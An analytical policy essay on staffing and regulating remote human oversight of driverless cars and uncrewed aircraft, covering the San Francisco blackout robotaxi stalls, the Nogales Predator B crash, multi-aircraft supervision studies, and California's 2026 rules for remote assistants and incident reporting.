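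Moving cars out of the affected area early reduces requests for help before a queue forms. Signals had been dark for about five hours when the surge in requests began, and by mid-afternoon Waymo was already bringing some cars back. It could have stopped accepting new rides in the area then and let passengers finish their trips. The cars should park nearby where possible, since a car that drives back to its depot has to cross more dark intersections and may send a request at each one. Stopping new rides would leave some people without a ride home on a night when they particularly needed one.

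Waymo could also limit how long a car waits in traffic. In its letter to Congress, Waymo says its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. A car with a stable connection but a long queue of requests ahead of its own would not meet that condition, and Waymo's filing to the CPUC describes its cars as waiting until an assistant responds. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4.

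A limit on fleet size would work, but it would remove cars every day of the year to protect against a few bad evenings, including cars that may be safer than the human drivers who would replace them. California's DMV gained the power to limit a company's fleet size, operating area and hours in April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Before that, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, though in 2023 it persuaded Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to halve its fleet after incidents that included cars blocking emergency crews.

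The SFMTA has made a better-targeted proposal that would have companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with city agencies, and update them as the fleets grow. Regulators could go further and let a company add cars in a city only after it has shown that its staff can handle a surge of requests from all of them. In its January filing, Waymo opposed addressing the blackout in the CPUC's current rule-making. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers topics such as permits and airports, and its table of contents lists no section on emergency plans or remote staffing.

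The DMV's new reports may also omit this kind of failure. Companies must now report when a driverless car stops in an active lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it, and whether several of their cars were immobilised at once. About 1,530 of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco would not count under this rule, because the cars eventually drove on. The CPUC collects data on such stops, but Waymo treats the details as confidential, so the city can't see how long they lasted or where they happened.

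### What Waymo changed, and what has tested it

By the end of January Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It had also built a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. When a car sees no light at an intersection, the signal may be dead or the car may be failing to see a working one, and knowing that the power is out makes a dead signal much more likely. In March the company told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and given its emergency-line staff more training. The fire and emergency departments had recommended that Waymo feed the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, but the company would not commit to doing so.

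These changes address the cause of the December surge well, but the blackout marking can't help with other kinds of emergency. After an earthquake, cars might send remote staff requests about rubble, closed bridges and people directing traffic by hand. As Waymo expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

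Two mass stalls have happened since, both under different conditions from those in San Francisco. On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. The stall shows that demand for help can jump without a blackout, since passengers in more than 100 cars may all call at once. It is not evidence that Baidu had too few remote staff, because *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reported that the cause was still unclear nine days later.

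The second stall came after the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the cars blocked traffic for hours.

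Waymo did a poor job that night of getting its cars out of a crowded area in time. The company had known the date of the fireworks all year and could have kept cars with low batteries away. The stall did not test the blackout update, because the traffic signals were not the problem.

Waymo could test the rest without waiting for another blackout. It could simulate several hundred cars in a district where every traffic signal is out, send their requests to the assistants on an ordinary shift without warning them, and publish how long the slowest responses took. The simulated cars wouldn't block anyone, and Waymo would learn how many assistants it needs to call in and how quickly they can start work.

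## Remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft: the Nogales crash and the lost link

An uncrewed aircraft that loses contact with its remote pilot keeps flying and burning fuel, whereas Waymo's stalled cars could stay stopped in the street until they received a response. Someone therefore has to plan before take-off what the aircraft will do on its own. In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a ground crew in Arizona turned to that plan for an aircraft whose engine they had shut down without realising it.

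The aircraft was a Predator B, which has a 20-metre wingspan and weighs up to 4.5 tonnes. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used it to watch the Mexican border, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. The aircraft hit a hillside near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

### A lever with two jobs

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever". On the console used for flying, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle position, which locked the iris.

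Shortly after the pilot began his second shift of the night at 3 a.m., his console froze, and he decided to fly from the camera console instead. The checklist required him to match the camera console's levers to those on the first console before switching, but he was in a hurry, didn't use the checklist and left the condition lever in the middle position. The shift time comes from the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007).

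| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console, with its lever in the fuel cut-off position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine failure warning appears |
| 03:35:03 | The ground station loses all data from the aircraft |
| 03:39:45 | An air traffic controller loses the aircraft's transponder signal |
| 03:40 | The pilot tells air traffic control that he has lost the link |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft crashes |

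The pilot had about two minutes to save the flight. He saw the aircraft losing altitude but didn't know why. The console used one tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The main screen wasn't showing engine data, which camera operators don't need. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP, the NTSB concluded that the second console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

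The crew instead concluded that the second console had frozen too. They switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft begin its lost-link procedure, which started with a climb at full power. But without fuel, the aircraft could only glide. To save its battery, it had already begun shutting down equipment, including its backup satellite link and its transponder, the device that gives controllers an aircraft's identity and altitude. It then descended too low for the ground station's radio to reach it.

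As on Air France 447, the pilot's first action created a second emergency, which he had to diagnose from poor displays. The crash was also a common-cause failure, because one lever in the wrong position stopped the engine, disabled the backup link and hid the aircraft from controllers.

### The pilot's training

The pilot had 3,571 flight hours, 519 of them on the older Predator A, but only 27 on the Predator B. The Predator A's console has no condition lever that needs matching. His training record listed five exercises he had not done, including handing over control on the ground and in the air. He had no Predator B simulator to practise on.

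An Air Force representative was responsible for approving General Atomics' pilots, but had not yet approved this one. A CBP employee who was still training to approve pilots had verbally allowed him to fly as long as an instructor was in the ground station. On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot called him on a mobile phone during the emergency. Ten days later, the Air Force representative rejected the application because the pilot had not finished his training.

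The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, and the unresolved console failures, poor maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors. A log recorded 16 console lock-ups since mid-December. Two had occurred that evening before take-off, and a technician had responded by swapping processor cards between the consoles. The NTSB pointed out that this might only have moved the fault to the backup.

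### Why a handover needs its own design

The two pilots of an airliner share one set of fuel levers, so the engines keep running when one pilot hands control to the other. At Nogales each console had its own levers, and when control moved between consoles, a lever position that had been a camera setting became an engine command.

The checklist could have prevented the crash. It required the crew to match the levers and to have a pilot at each console, ready to switch back. But people skip checklists when they are in a hurry, as they are when a console freezes. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew had shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft after switching positions, but restarted it.

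A more dependable remedy is for the equipment to block a transfer while the lever positions do not match. Engineers proposed this after the crash, but by October 2007 the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it. The block should compare the new console's lever positions with the aircraft's actual settings, because a frozen console may show its lever positions incorrectly.

A checklist is still necessary for information that lever positions don't show, such as the aircraft's clearance, its remaining fuel and what it will do if the link fails. The pilot who set up the Nogales flight had programmed an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet. Nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to an area where it was supposed to stay between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, so even with a working engine, the aircraft could have left its protected airspace after losing the link.

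### What a data link has to provide

A remote pilot depends on a command-and-control link, which carries instructions to the aircraft and data on its position and condition back to the pilot. The link's availability is the share of time it works. A link with 99.9 percent availability is out for nearly nine hours a year, which could be one long outage or more than 31,000 one-second interruptions.

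Engineers therefore also specify continuity, the chance that a working link will keep working for as long as the pilot needs it. If a link fails on average once in 1,000 hours, about one ten-hour flight in a hundred will lose it. The third quantity is latency. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way, during which an aircraft at 120 knots moves 15 metres. The delay hardly affects an instruction to change course, but it makes correcting for a gust just above the runway much harder.

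An operator must state all three for the place and the task. CBP had permission to fly along 344 miles of the border, but its direct radio link covered only 175 of them. The backup satellite link let the pilot control the aircraft only through the autopilot's settings for height, speed and heading.

### One lost-link procedure, step by step

No link is perfect, so the aircraft also needs a procedure that controllers can predict. They can't talk to it, but if they know where it will go, they can keep other aircraft away. Before the crash, the Predator B's procedure worked like this:

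1. The aircraft turns to a preset heading and climbs at full power for 51 seconds. It skips this step if it is already near or above its preset lost-link altitude.
2. It flies to a point 2.5 nautical miles away along that heading, at the lost-link altitude.
3. When it reaches the point and the altitude, or after 30 minutes if that comes first, it starts following a stored route.
4. It keeps following the route until the pilot regains the link. If that never happens, it runs out of fuel and crashes somewhere along the way.

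When the link is lost, the pilot must immediately tell air traffic control the aircraft's call sign, transponder code, lost-link route, last known position, programmed speed, remaining fuel, and how it will fly to its holding area.

At Nogales the pilot reported the lost link about five minutes after the data stopped, and he never discussed the route with the controllers. They expected the aircraft to follow the same course as in earlier lost-link events, at 15,000 feet, but it was gliding down through airspace that other aircraft could use. A controller blocked the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground. Neither he nor the pilot declared an emergency, although doing so would have alerted neighbouring controllers and other pilots. CBP had also changed some of the stored routes without telling air traffic control.

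The last step was a poor plan even when everything else worked. A contractor chose the points on the routes using a satellite imagery website, where some pictures were up to three years old. Neither the contractor nor CBP used another method to check that the points avoided populated areas. The NTSB recommended adding a safe zone for a crash landing and a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link. Some aircraft can now land themselves, so they don't need a crash site or a pilot to finish the flight.

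### One person, several aircraft

The NTSB doubted that one pilot was enough to operate a Predator B and asked CBP to have a backup readily available. Companies now want one person to supervise several aircraft.

Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested this at NASA with 15 military drone pilots (*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). Each pilot spent 40 minutes with one simulated aircraft, 40 with three and 40 with five. The pilots sent the aircraft to survey sites and steered them away from other traffic when an alert sounded.

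| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to a traffic alert | 12.1 s | 15.0 s | 15.2 s |
| Conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time wasted at each site | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Surveys completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

The pilots put safety ahead of efficiency. They answered alarms nearly as fast with five aircraft as with one, but were much slower at tasks that no alarm prompted, such as sending an aircraft on after it had finished a survey. Only one of the three losses of separation came from a late response; in the other two, the pilot returned to the planned route too soon. Workload rose with the number of aircraft, and pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

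Radio calls alone can fill a supervisor's time. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) describes another NASA simulation, in which 12 pilots each managed either four or twelve air taxis. Their workload ratings were close to the top of the scale when they managed twelve. Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign were common with both four and twelve.

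Saephan and Sadler then modelled the calls as a queue. If a call lasts S seconds on average and the pilot spends a fraction ρ of the time on calls, the average wait before a new call can start is

S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With four aircraft, ρ is 0.28 and the wait is about 6 seconds. With twelve, ρ is 0.80 and the wait is 56 seconds, so tripling the number of aircraft makes the wait more than nine times as long. The formula probably overestimates the waits, because it assumes that call lengths vary much more than they did in the measurements. A standard correction cuts both waits by more than 40 percent. But the model also leaves out the pilot's other work and the time needed to switch between calls, both of which would lengthen the waits.

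The most favourable result comes from Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Alphabet. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six Wing pilots supervise simulated delivery drones, about 30 at a time in one session and up to 96 in another. The pilots' workload, measured with body sensors and eye tracking, stayed below the overload threshold throughout and, in normal flight, did not rise detectably with the number of drones. Adams and colleagues say the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse.

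A test of six people and one very capable system is too little to support that conclusion. Wing's drones deliver parcels without help, and the pilots could intervene only by pausing new departures or ordering drones to land. The experiment left out the order to land. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not responded to worsening weather when checked more than two minutes after the weather report changed. They did better in the second session, which had more drones, probably because they had learned to expect the change.

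*GURU* (2026) reports that in an earlier field study by Adams and others, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. A NASA working group has suggested that workload depends on how many situations need a human, rather than on the number of aircraft. That would explain why 96 parcel drones can be easier to supervise than five aircraft that need a person for every turn.

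### When two aircraft need attention together

Average workload doesn't show how busy a pilot is at the most demanding moments. When Monk and colleagues set up two traffic conflicts at once, pilots usually dealt first with the aircraft already on their main display. They took about 30 seconds to respond to the other aircraft's conflict, compared with 15 when it was the only conflict. Some didn't notice the second conflict until its alarm became more urgent.

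With two conflicts, the first response took about 17 seconds and the second about 13 more. If each further conflict also added 13 seconds, the fourth aircraft would wait about 56 seconds for a response. That would be too late, because the display's caution level covered conflicts predicted up to 55 seconds ahead. As with Waymo's staffing, months of normal operation would not reveal the problem.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) found a similar pattern in people recruited online who watched simulated drone missions. Their median workload scores were 66 and 72.5 in the simpler scenarios, but 86 and 84.5 when several events happened at once and at least one drone failed to respond correctly.

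A single failure can also affect every aircraft a pilot is supervising, as the San Francisco blackout did with Waymo's cars. If a ground station failed and cut the links to five aircraft at once, the rules for the Nogales flight would have required their pilot to report 35 items to air traffic control immediately. An operator should therefore limit the number of aircraft per pilot to what one pilot can manage in such a case, or let the aircraft handle the urgent tasks themselves. About 70 percent of the pilots in Monk's study were comfortable with automation avoiding traffic by itself when a threat required immediate action.

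### What the rules require of pilots and operators

International rules still require a qualified pilot and add duties for the company. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, has had standards for remote pilot licences since 2022. Its new standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. These standards require the company to hold an operator certificate. Separate standards, applicable from the same day, cover certification of the aircraft and the ground station, so a console like the one at Nogales is part of what a regulator must approve. Freight News reports that countries can use the new standards for cargo flights and aerial work, while passenger aircraft are left to future work.

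The European Union has a "certified category" for the riskiest uncrewed operations, such as carrying people or flying large aircraft over crowds. The regulator certifies the aircraft and the operator and, where applicable, licenses the remote pilot. The EU created the category in 2019. In 2024 it adopted rules for keeping certified aircraft airworthy, but in 2025 it was still working on detailed rules for flight operations and pilot licences.

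The United States is moving furthest from relying on an individual pilot. Under Part 107, the existing rules for small drones, a certified remote pilot must normally keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time without a waiver. The proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight at or below 400 feet. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, according to AirData's *Part 108*, but not ones carrying people.

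Part 108 would place responsibility mainly on organisations. A company would need FAA authorisation, and its aircraft would have to meet technical standards. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the operation and flight coordinators would oversee the flights, but neither role would require a pilot's certificate. Automation would handle most of the tasks that now depend on a pilot's skill.

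This fits the Nogales crash, where much of the failure lay in maintenance, training and oversight. But the coordinator is still a human fallback whenever the company's procedures call for one, whether or not the law requires a certificate.

The proposal would also shift some of the work of avoiding collisions to pilots of crewed aircraft. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026, and Congress's audit office later reported gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still unpublished on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline.

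### Plans for cargo and passengers

Part 108 would not help Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no pilot on board. Wisk and NASA have simulated one ground supervisor overseeing three autonomous aircraft on instrument routes around San Francisco Bay, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. They measured response times to radio calls, delays in other tasks, awareness and workload. The research is meant to support later operating procedures and does not give Wisk permission to carry passengers.

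Reliable Robotics is starting with cargo. In 2023 it flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft used by many small freight airlines, with nobody on board and a remote pilot supervising. The FAA accepted the company's certification plan the same year, which settled how the company would show that its system meets the rules but did not certify the system.

By November 2024, the FAA had certified five American operators to deliver packages by small drone beyond visual line of sight in limited areas, with each remote pilot allowed to manage more than one aircraft, according to Saephan and Sadler.

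## Rules for people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would let people oversee drone flights without a pilot's certificate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made a similar choice for driverless cars in regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. Remote assistants, who advise the cars, need only a driving licence and the company's own training, while remote drivers need a state permit.

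The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), calls these the most comprehensive rules of their kind in the country. It also mentions "permitting" for drivers and assistants together, which could suggest that both need permits. An earlier draft required this, but the adopted text does not.

### What California requires of remote staff

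The testing rules published by the California DMV set these requirements:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Correct type for the vehicle, held for three years | Any valid licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no recent at-fault crash with injuries, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
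| Training | Company certifies the person for each task | Company certifies the person for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it will limit fatigue | No requirement |

Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop in its lane and follow instructions from police and firefighters. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services. According to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, the regulations took effect on the day they were adopted, and the sections on remote staff give no later start date.

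The company decides what to teach and what counts as a pass. It must certify an assistant before sending him questions about school buses, for example, but it can set the allowed error rate at one answer in 50 or one in 5,000. It must also describe how it calculates how many assistants it needs, but the regulations set no minimum and do not require it to test its method against an emergency like the San Francisco blackout.

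The draft permit requirement for remote assistants would have given the state a list of who was doing the job. A January version of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows the requirement crossed out. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department says it accepted companies' argument that a permit meant for monitoring driving records made little sense for assistants, who give guidance while the car keeps control. The department added that assistants often join and leave companies, so individual permits would be a burden.

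High turnover among remote assistants is a weak reason for less oversight. It means many of those on duty will be new, so the quality of the company's training matters more.

### Foreign licences and long shifts

California's regulation requires a "valid driver's license" but doesn't say where it must be issued. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV told a legislative committee that foreign licences count, so companies may keep using staff abroad. A licence from the Philippines is weak evidence that someone can interpret a Californian street scene, but so is an American one. The remote assistant who wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus in Austin worked in Michigan. A test using images of Californian streets would be better evidence than either licence.

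Remote drivers with foreign licences create a more practical problem. California defines the disqualifying violations by its own traffic code, and companies must enrol remote drivers in a state programme that alerts employers when a driver's record changes. That programme can't be expected to report a drink-driving conviction in Manila. If a company wants to use remote drivers abroad, the DMV should require it to show how it will learn of such convictions.

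Limits on remote drivers' working hours depend on the vehicle's weight. A remote driver of a heavy commercial vehicle, rated at 10,001 pounds or more, must follow the same rules as a trucker in the cab. The Assembly's paper gives these as 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although California's taxi and ride-hailing drivers must take a six-hour break after driving for 12 hours in a day. The requirements for remote assistants set no limit on hours, even for those who advise heavy commercial vehicles.

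Rules on truckers' hours are also a poor model for remote driving. They limit the fatigue of someone who drives continuously, but a remote driver may spend most of a shift waiting and then have to act immediately. Mackworth's vigilance experiments suggest that attention fades long before a driver reaches such a limit, so a company also needs to plan breaks and changes of task within the shift.

### Thirty seconds to answer

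Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless vehicles lighter than 10,001 pounds have had to certify that they have a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and enough staff to answer it within 30 seconds. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms the effective date. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. An official standing beside the vehicle must also be able to reach someone through its voice link within 30 seconds. For heavy vehicles, companies must include the same telephone deadline in the plan they write for first responders.

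The rule forbids long waits on hold like those during the San Francisco blackout by requiring companies to answer within 30 seconds, but it sets no deadline for moving the car. A company could answer in time, explain that its assistants are busy, and still leave the car in front of a fire engine for half an hour.

The certification also does not specify how many calls the company must be ready for. If ten dispatchers call at once, the company needs ten suitable people free within half a minute. The monthly form for reporting stuck vehicles has no field for how long a caller waited, so the DMV would learn of a missed deadline only from the caller or by asking the company.

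A second duty may do more to prevent a jam. An emergency official can send a company a message marking an area to avoid, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or stay out within two minutes. If such a system had existed in December 2025, San Francisco could have ordered the cars away from the dark streets hours before the surge in requests. The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, though, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave.

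### Why the disengagement reports ended

For more than a decade, California made companies report how often their test vehicles' automation disengaged. Journalists and investors often divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. The new regulations ended those reports.

Under the old rule, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over. Companies could judge differently when safety required it, so ranking them by their disengagements could be misleading.

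| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Quiet suburbs | City centre |
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Difficult junctions crossed | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Software errors at those junctions | 20 | 50 |
| Errors for which the driver took over | 10 | 50 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors per 1,000 difficult junctions | 20 | 1 |

Company A scores five times better in the ranking, but its software makes mistakes 20 times as often at a difficult junction. Its good score comes mostly from driving on easy roads, and the rest comes from reluctant drivers who let the car continue through half of its errors and were lucky that nothing happened. If A's manager told the drivers to step in at every error, the cars would become safer, but the company's score would fall by half.

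The DMV gave similar reasons for its decision, writing that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies had collectively opposed its proposal to expand the reports and had argued for measures more closely tied to safety. They had an obvious interest in ending embarrassing comparisons between companies, but their argument for better measures was sound.

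### What the new reports count

Companies have had to report four other things since 26 August 2026, 120 days after the regulations took effect.

A company must report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the automation from driving reliably. The report must include the time, the place and a plain-language account of the cause. The company must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine.

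When a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it, the company reports how many minutes the vehicle was immobilised, what staff tried before that, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a railway line.

A test vehicle's braking counts as hard braking if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and reduces the speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). The company must also identify what the car's software registered as the reason for braking, and one possible answer is "no recognized object".

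*Mileage.* The company reports the miles each vehicle drove in automated mode every month.

Hard braking and immobilisations are better measures than disengagements in one respect, because a nervous or reluctant test driver has less influence over them. A company can't improve its braking figures by telling its drivers not to take over. But the braking rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes most of the streets in central San Francisco. The rule also covers only testing, according to the Assembly's paper, so it provides no data on hard braking in a commercial robotaxi service.

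The count of system failures still has both weaknesses of the old reports. It includes a failure only if the driver took over, so Company A's record would still look better because its drivers are reluctant to do so. Driving on easy roads would also improve the record. Companies give the coordinates of each failure but do not break down their mileage by location, so an analyst can see that ten failures happened in the city centre but not how many miles the cars drove there. Companies could easily fix this by reporting mileage by type of road, since the cars already record where they go.

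Outsiders also lose some information that the old reports contained. They could compare a company with its own past if it tested on the same roads and gave its drivers the same instructions, although ranking different companies meant little. That series of reports has now stopped. The DMV also used to publish the disengagement reports, whereas the sections creating the new reports require companies to submit them but don't require the department to publish them.

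The more serious loss is of reports about mistakes that the automation doesn't recognise. Suppose the operator in Tempe had been watching the road and braked for Elaine Herzberg. Under the old rule, this would plainly have been a disengagement. Under the new one, Uber could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned, since the software was doing what its engineers had designed it to do. The DMV might reject that argument, because its definition includes degraded performance, but it would first have to hear of the event. Precautionary takeovers include many false alarms, but also cases in which a person noticed a danger that the car had missed.

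None of the new reports covers the answers that remote assistants give. If a car illegally passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it bad advice, but didn't brake hard, get stuck or hit anyone, the incident would not appear in any of the four counts. A police officer who saw it could issue a notice of noncompliance, which is also new in the 2026 rules, and the company would have to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no set penalty, and an officer has to be there to issue one.

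### The United Nations rules

Regulators elsewhere have focused more on the company as a whole. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum approved one regulation for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, and a global technical regulation for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The regulation for type-approval countries is still in its objection period, which runs to the end of January 2027. Governments have to write the global technical regulation into their own law before it binds anyone.

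Both are built around a safety management system and a safety case. A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find and control risks, from design to daily operation, with named people responsible. Uber's automated-driving division had no such system when its car killed Herzberg. The safety case applies to the particular automated driving system. Together they can expose a bad assumption before anyone is hurt, if the authority's assessors are good enough to find it.

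The UN rules cover features both with and without a fallback user. A company running a driverless service would naturally use its safety case to justify relying on remote intervention, with evidence on how often remote assistants err and what the car does when nobody answers. But the underlying agreements concern vehicles and their equipment, so each country still decides who may work as a remote assistant, for how long and with what training.

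California also requires a comprehensive description of the company's safety case. Covington, a law firm, counts 14 safety areas that the description must address. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. The department dropped a proposal that companies submit a revised version within ten business days of any important change, after companies complained that "important" was unclear.

This leaves a gap for remote staffing. A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it moves to a new type of road or a new area, changes its hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph, but it can double the number of cars per assistant without applying again. In the queue calculation for the blackout, increasing the fleet by half without adding staff more than tripled the wait. A change like that should require a new safety case, just as a change of speed does.

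### Germany, Britain and Congress

In 2021, Germany allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas and created the role of technical supervisor, which is much like that of the remote assistant. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, for example when it can't continue without breaking a traffic rule. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so the supervisor doesn't need to watch it constantly. A 2022 ordinance set qualifications for supervisors, including a degree or equivalent training in a technical field such as vehicle engineering, a driving licence, and instruction from the manufacturer.

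An engineering degree may help a supervisor understand a fault message, but it does not teach them to tell whether a school bus has its lights on. Germany's degree requirement may also make supervisors scarce, which would push companies to assign more vehicles to each one. A practical test of the job would be fairer and more informative.

Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, in force since 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It lets a person at a control station drive a car on public roads within an approved area. Separate rules make sense because remote driving is far more sensitive to latency than remote supervision is.

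Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places responsibility on organisations. When no one on board could take charge of a vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with problems. A person on board who could take charge can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself, but must respond to a takeover request. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold what the law requires, and it allows inspectors to investigate incidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame. Most of these protections are not yet in force, as the government plans to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027, after pilot services.

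The United States has no federal qualification for remote assistants. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would require manufacturers to have a safety case and would restrict states' power to set standards for automated vehicles. Senator Markey's office was preparing a bill on remote staff when it published its findings in March. Covington reports that the Teamsters, the union that represents many truckers, have vowed to challenge California's rules in court and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

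Covington warns that federal law may already override some of the equipment rules, such as the one requiring a voice link in the vehicle. A state certificate for remote staff would probably be easier to defend, because states have always licensed drivers while the federal government has regulated vehicles. A broadly worded federal law could still remove the states' power to issue one, and Congress would then need to provide its own certificate.

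### Should an adviser need a certificate?

Companies object that rules written for drivers don't suit advisers, and they are partly right. A remote assistant doesn't steer, so an old parking-lot collision is weak evidence of how well they judge a camera image. Requiring all of a driver's qualifications would exclude capable people, including some whose disabilities prevent them from driving, without improving safety. It could also lead companies to employ fewer assistants, which would leave vehicles waiting longer for help.

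Aviation shows that a regulator can certify advisers without treating them as drivers. Flight dispatchers at American airlines plan routes and fuel, watch the progress of several flights at once and warn crews about weather or closed airports. They never fly the aircraft and do not need a pilot's licence, but they need an FAA certificate. A candidate must be at least 23 and pass a written and a practical test, usually after a course of at least 200 hours. The airline must check each dispatcher's competence every year and have them spend at least five hours observing flights from the cockpit or a simulator. A dispatcher's shift normally may not exceed ten hours.

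The dispatcher and the captain also share legal responsibility for planning the flight and deciding to delay it, and both must agree that it can depart safely. The law therefore treats advice as a safety task when wrong advice could kill someone, even though another person has the controls.

Remote assistants are only partly comparable to aircraft dispatchers. Dispatchers do much of their work before departure, and the captain on board can question their advice. A remote assistant may have only seconds to answer a narrow question, and the only check on the answer is the car's software, which requested help because its own confidence was low. A 200-hour course in subjects such as meteorology would be excessive for someone who identifies objects such as plastic bags. But certification should test remote assistants for errors more strictly than it tests dispatchers, because no captain can catch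 their mistakes.

The rules for airline dispatchers also share a weakness with California's. An airline must have enough dispatchers to keep proper control of its flights, but the rules set no fixed limit on flights per dispatcher. A fixed limit would be crude in either job, because one aircraft in a storm can take more attention than ten in clear skies. The alternative is to test the whole operation under a heavy load, which neither set of rules requires.

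### What a certificate would have to test

A useful certificate would have one part for the individual assistant and one for the company, since even an excellent assistant can't answer a request stuck behind fifty others. The table lists what each part should test, based on the failures described so far, and how much of it California or another jurisdiction already requires.

| Item | A suitable test | Existing law |
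|---|---|---|
| Competence | Recorded requests with known answers, for each type the person handles | Partly covered: California requires training and assessment but sets no pass mark |
| Recent practice | Rare requests mixed into normal work every few weeks | Not covered in California |
| Workload | Accuracy late in a shift and during busy periods | Partly covered: fatigue plans for remote drivers, hours limits for heavy vehicles |
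| Latency | Time from the event to the answer's arrival, including the slowest cases | No numerical limit in California |
| Link loss | Cutting the link at awkward places and recording where the vehicle stops | Partly covered: companies describe their backups |
| Surge staffing | An unannounced simulated emergency with the ordinary shift on duty | Partly covered: companies describe how they set staff numbers |
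| Error checking | Known questions hidden among real ones, and a second opinion on dangerous answers | Not covered in California |
| Audit | Outside examiners who choose the date and the records | Partly covered: the DMV can request information and consult experts |
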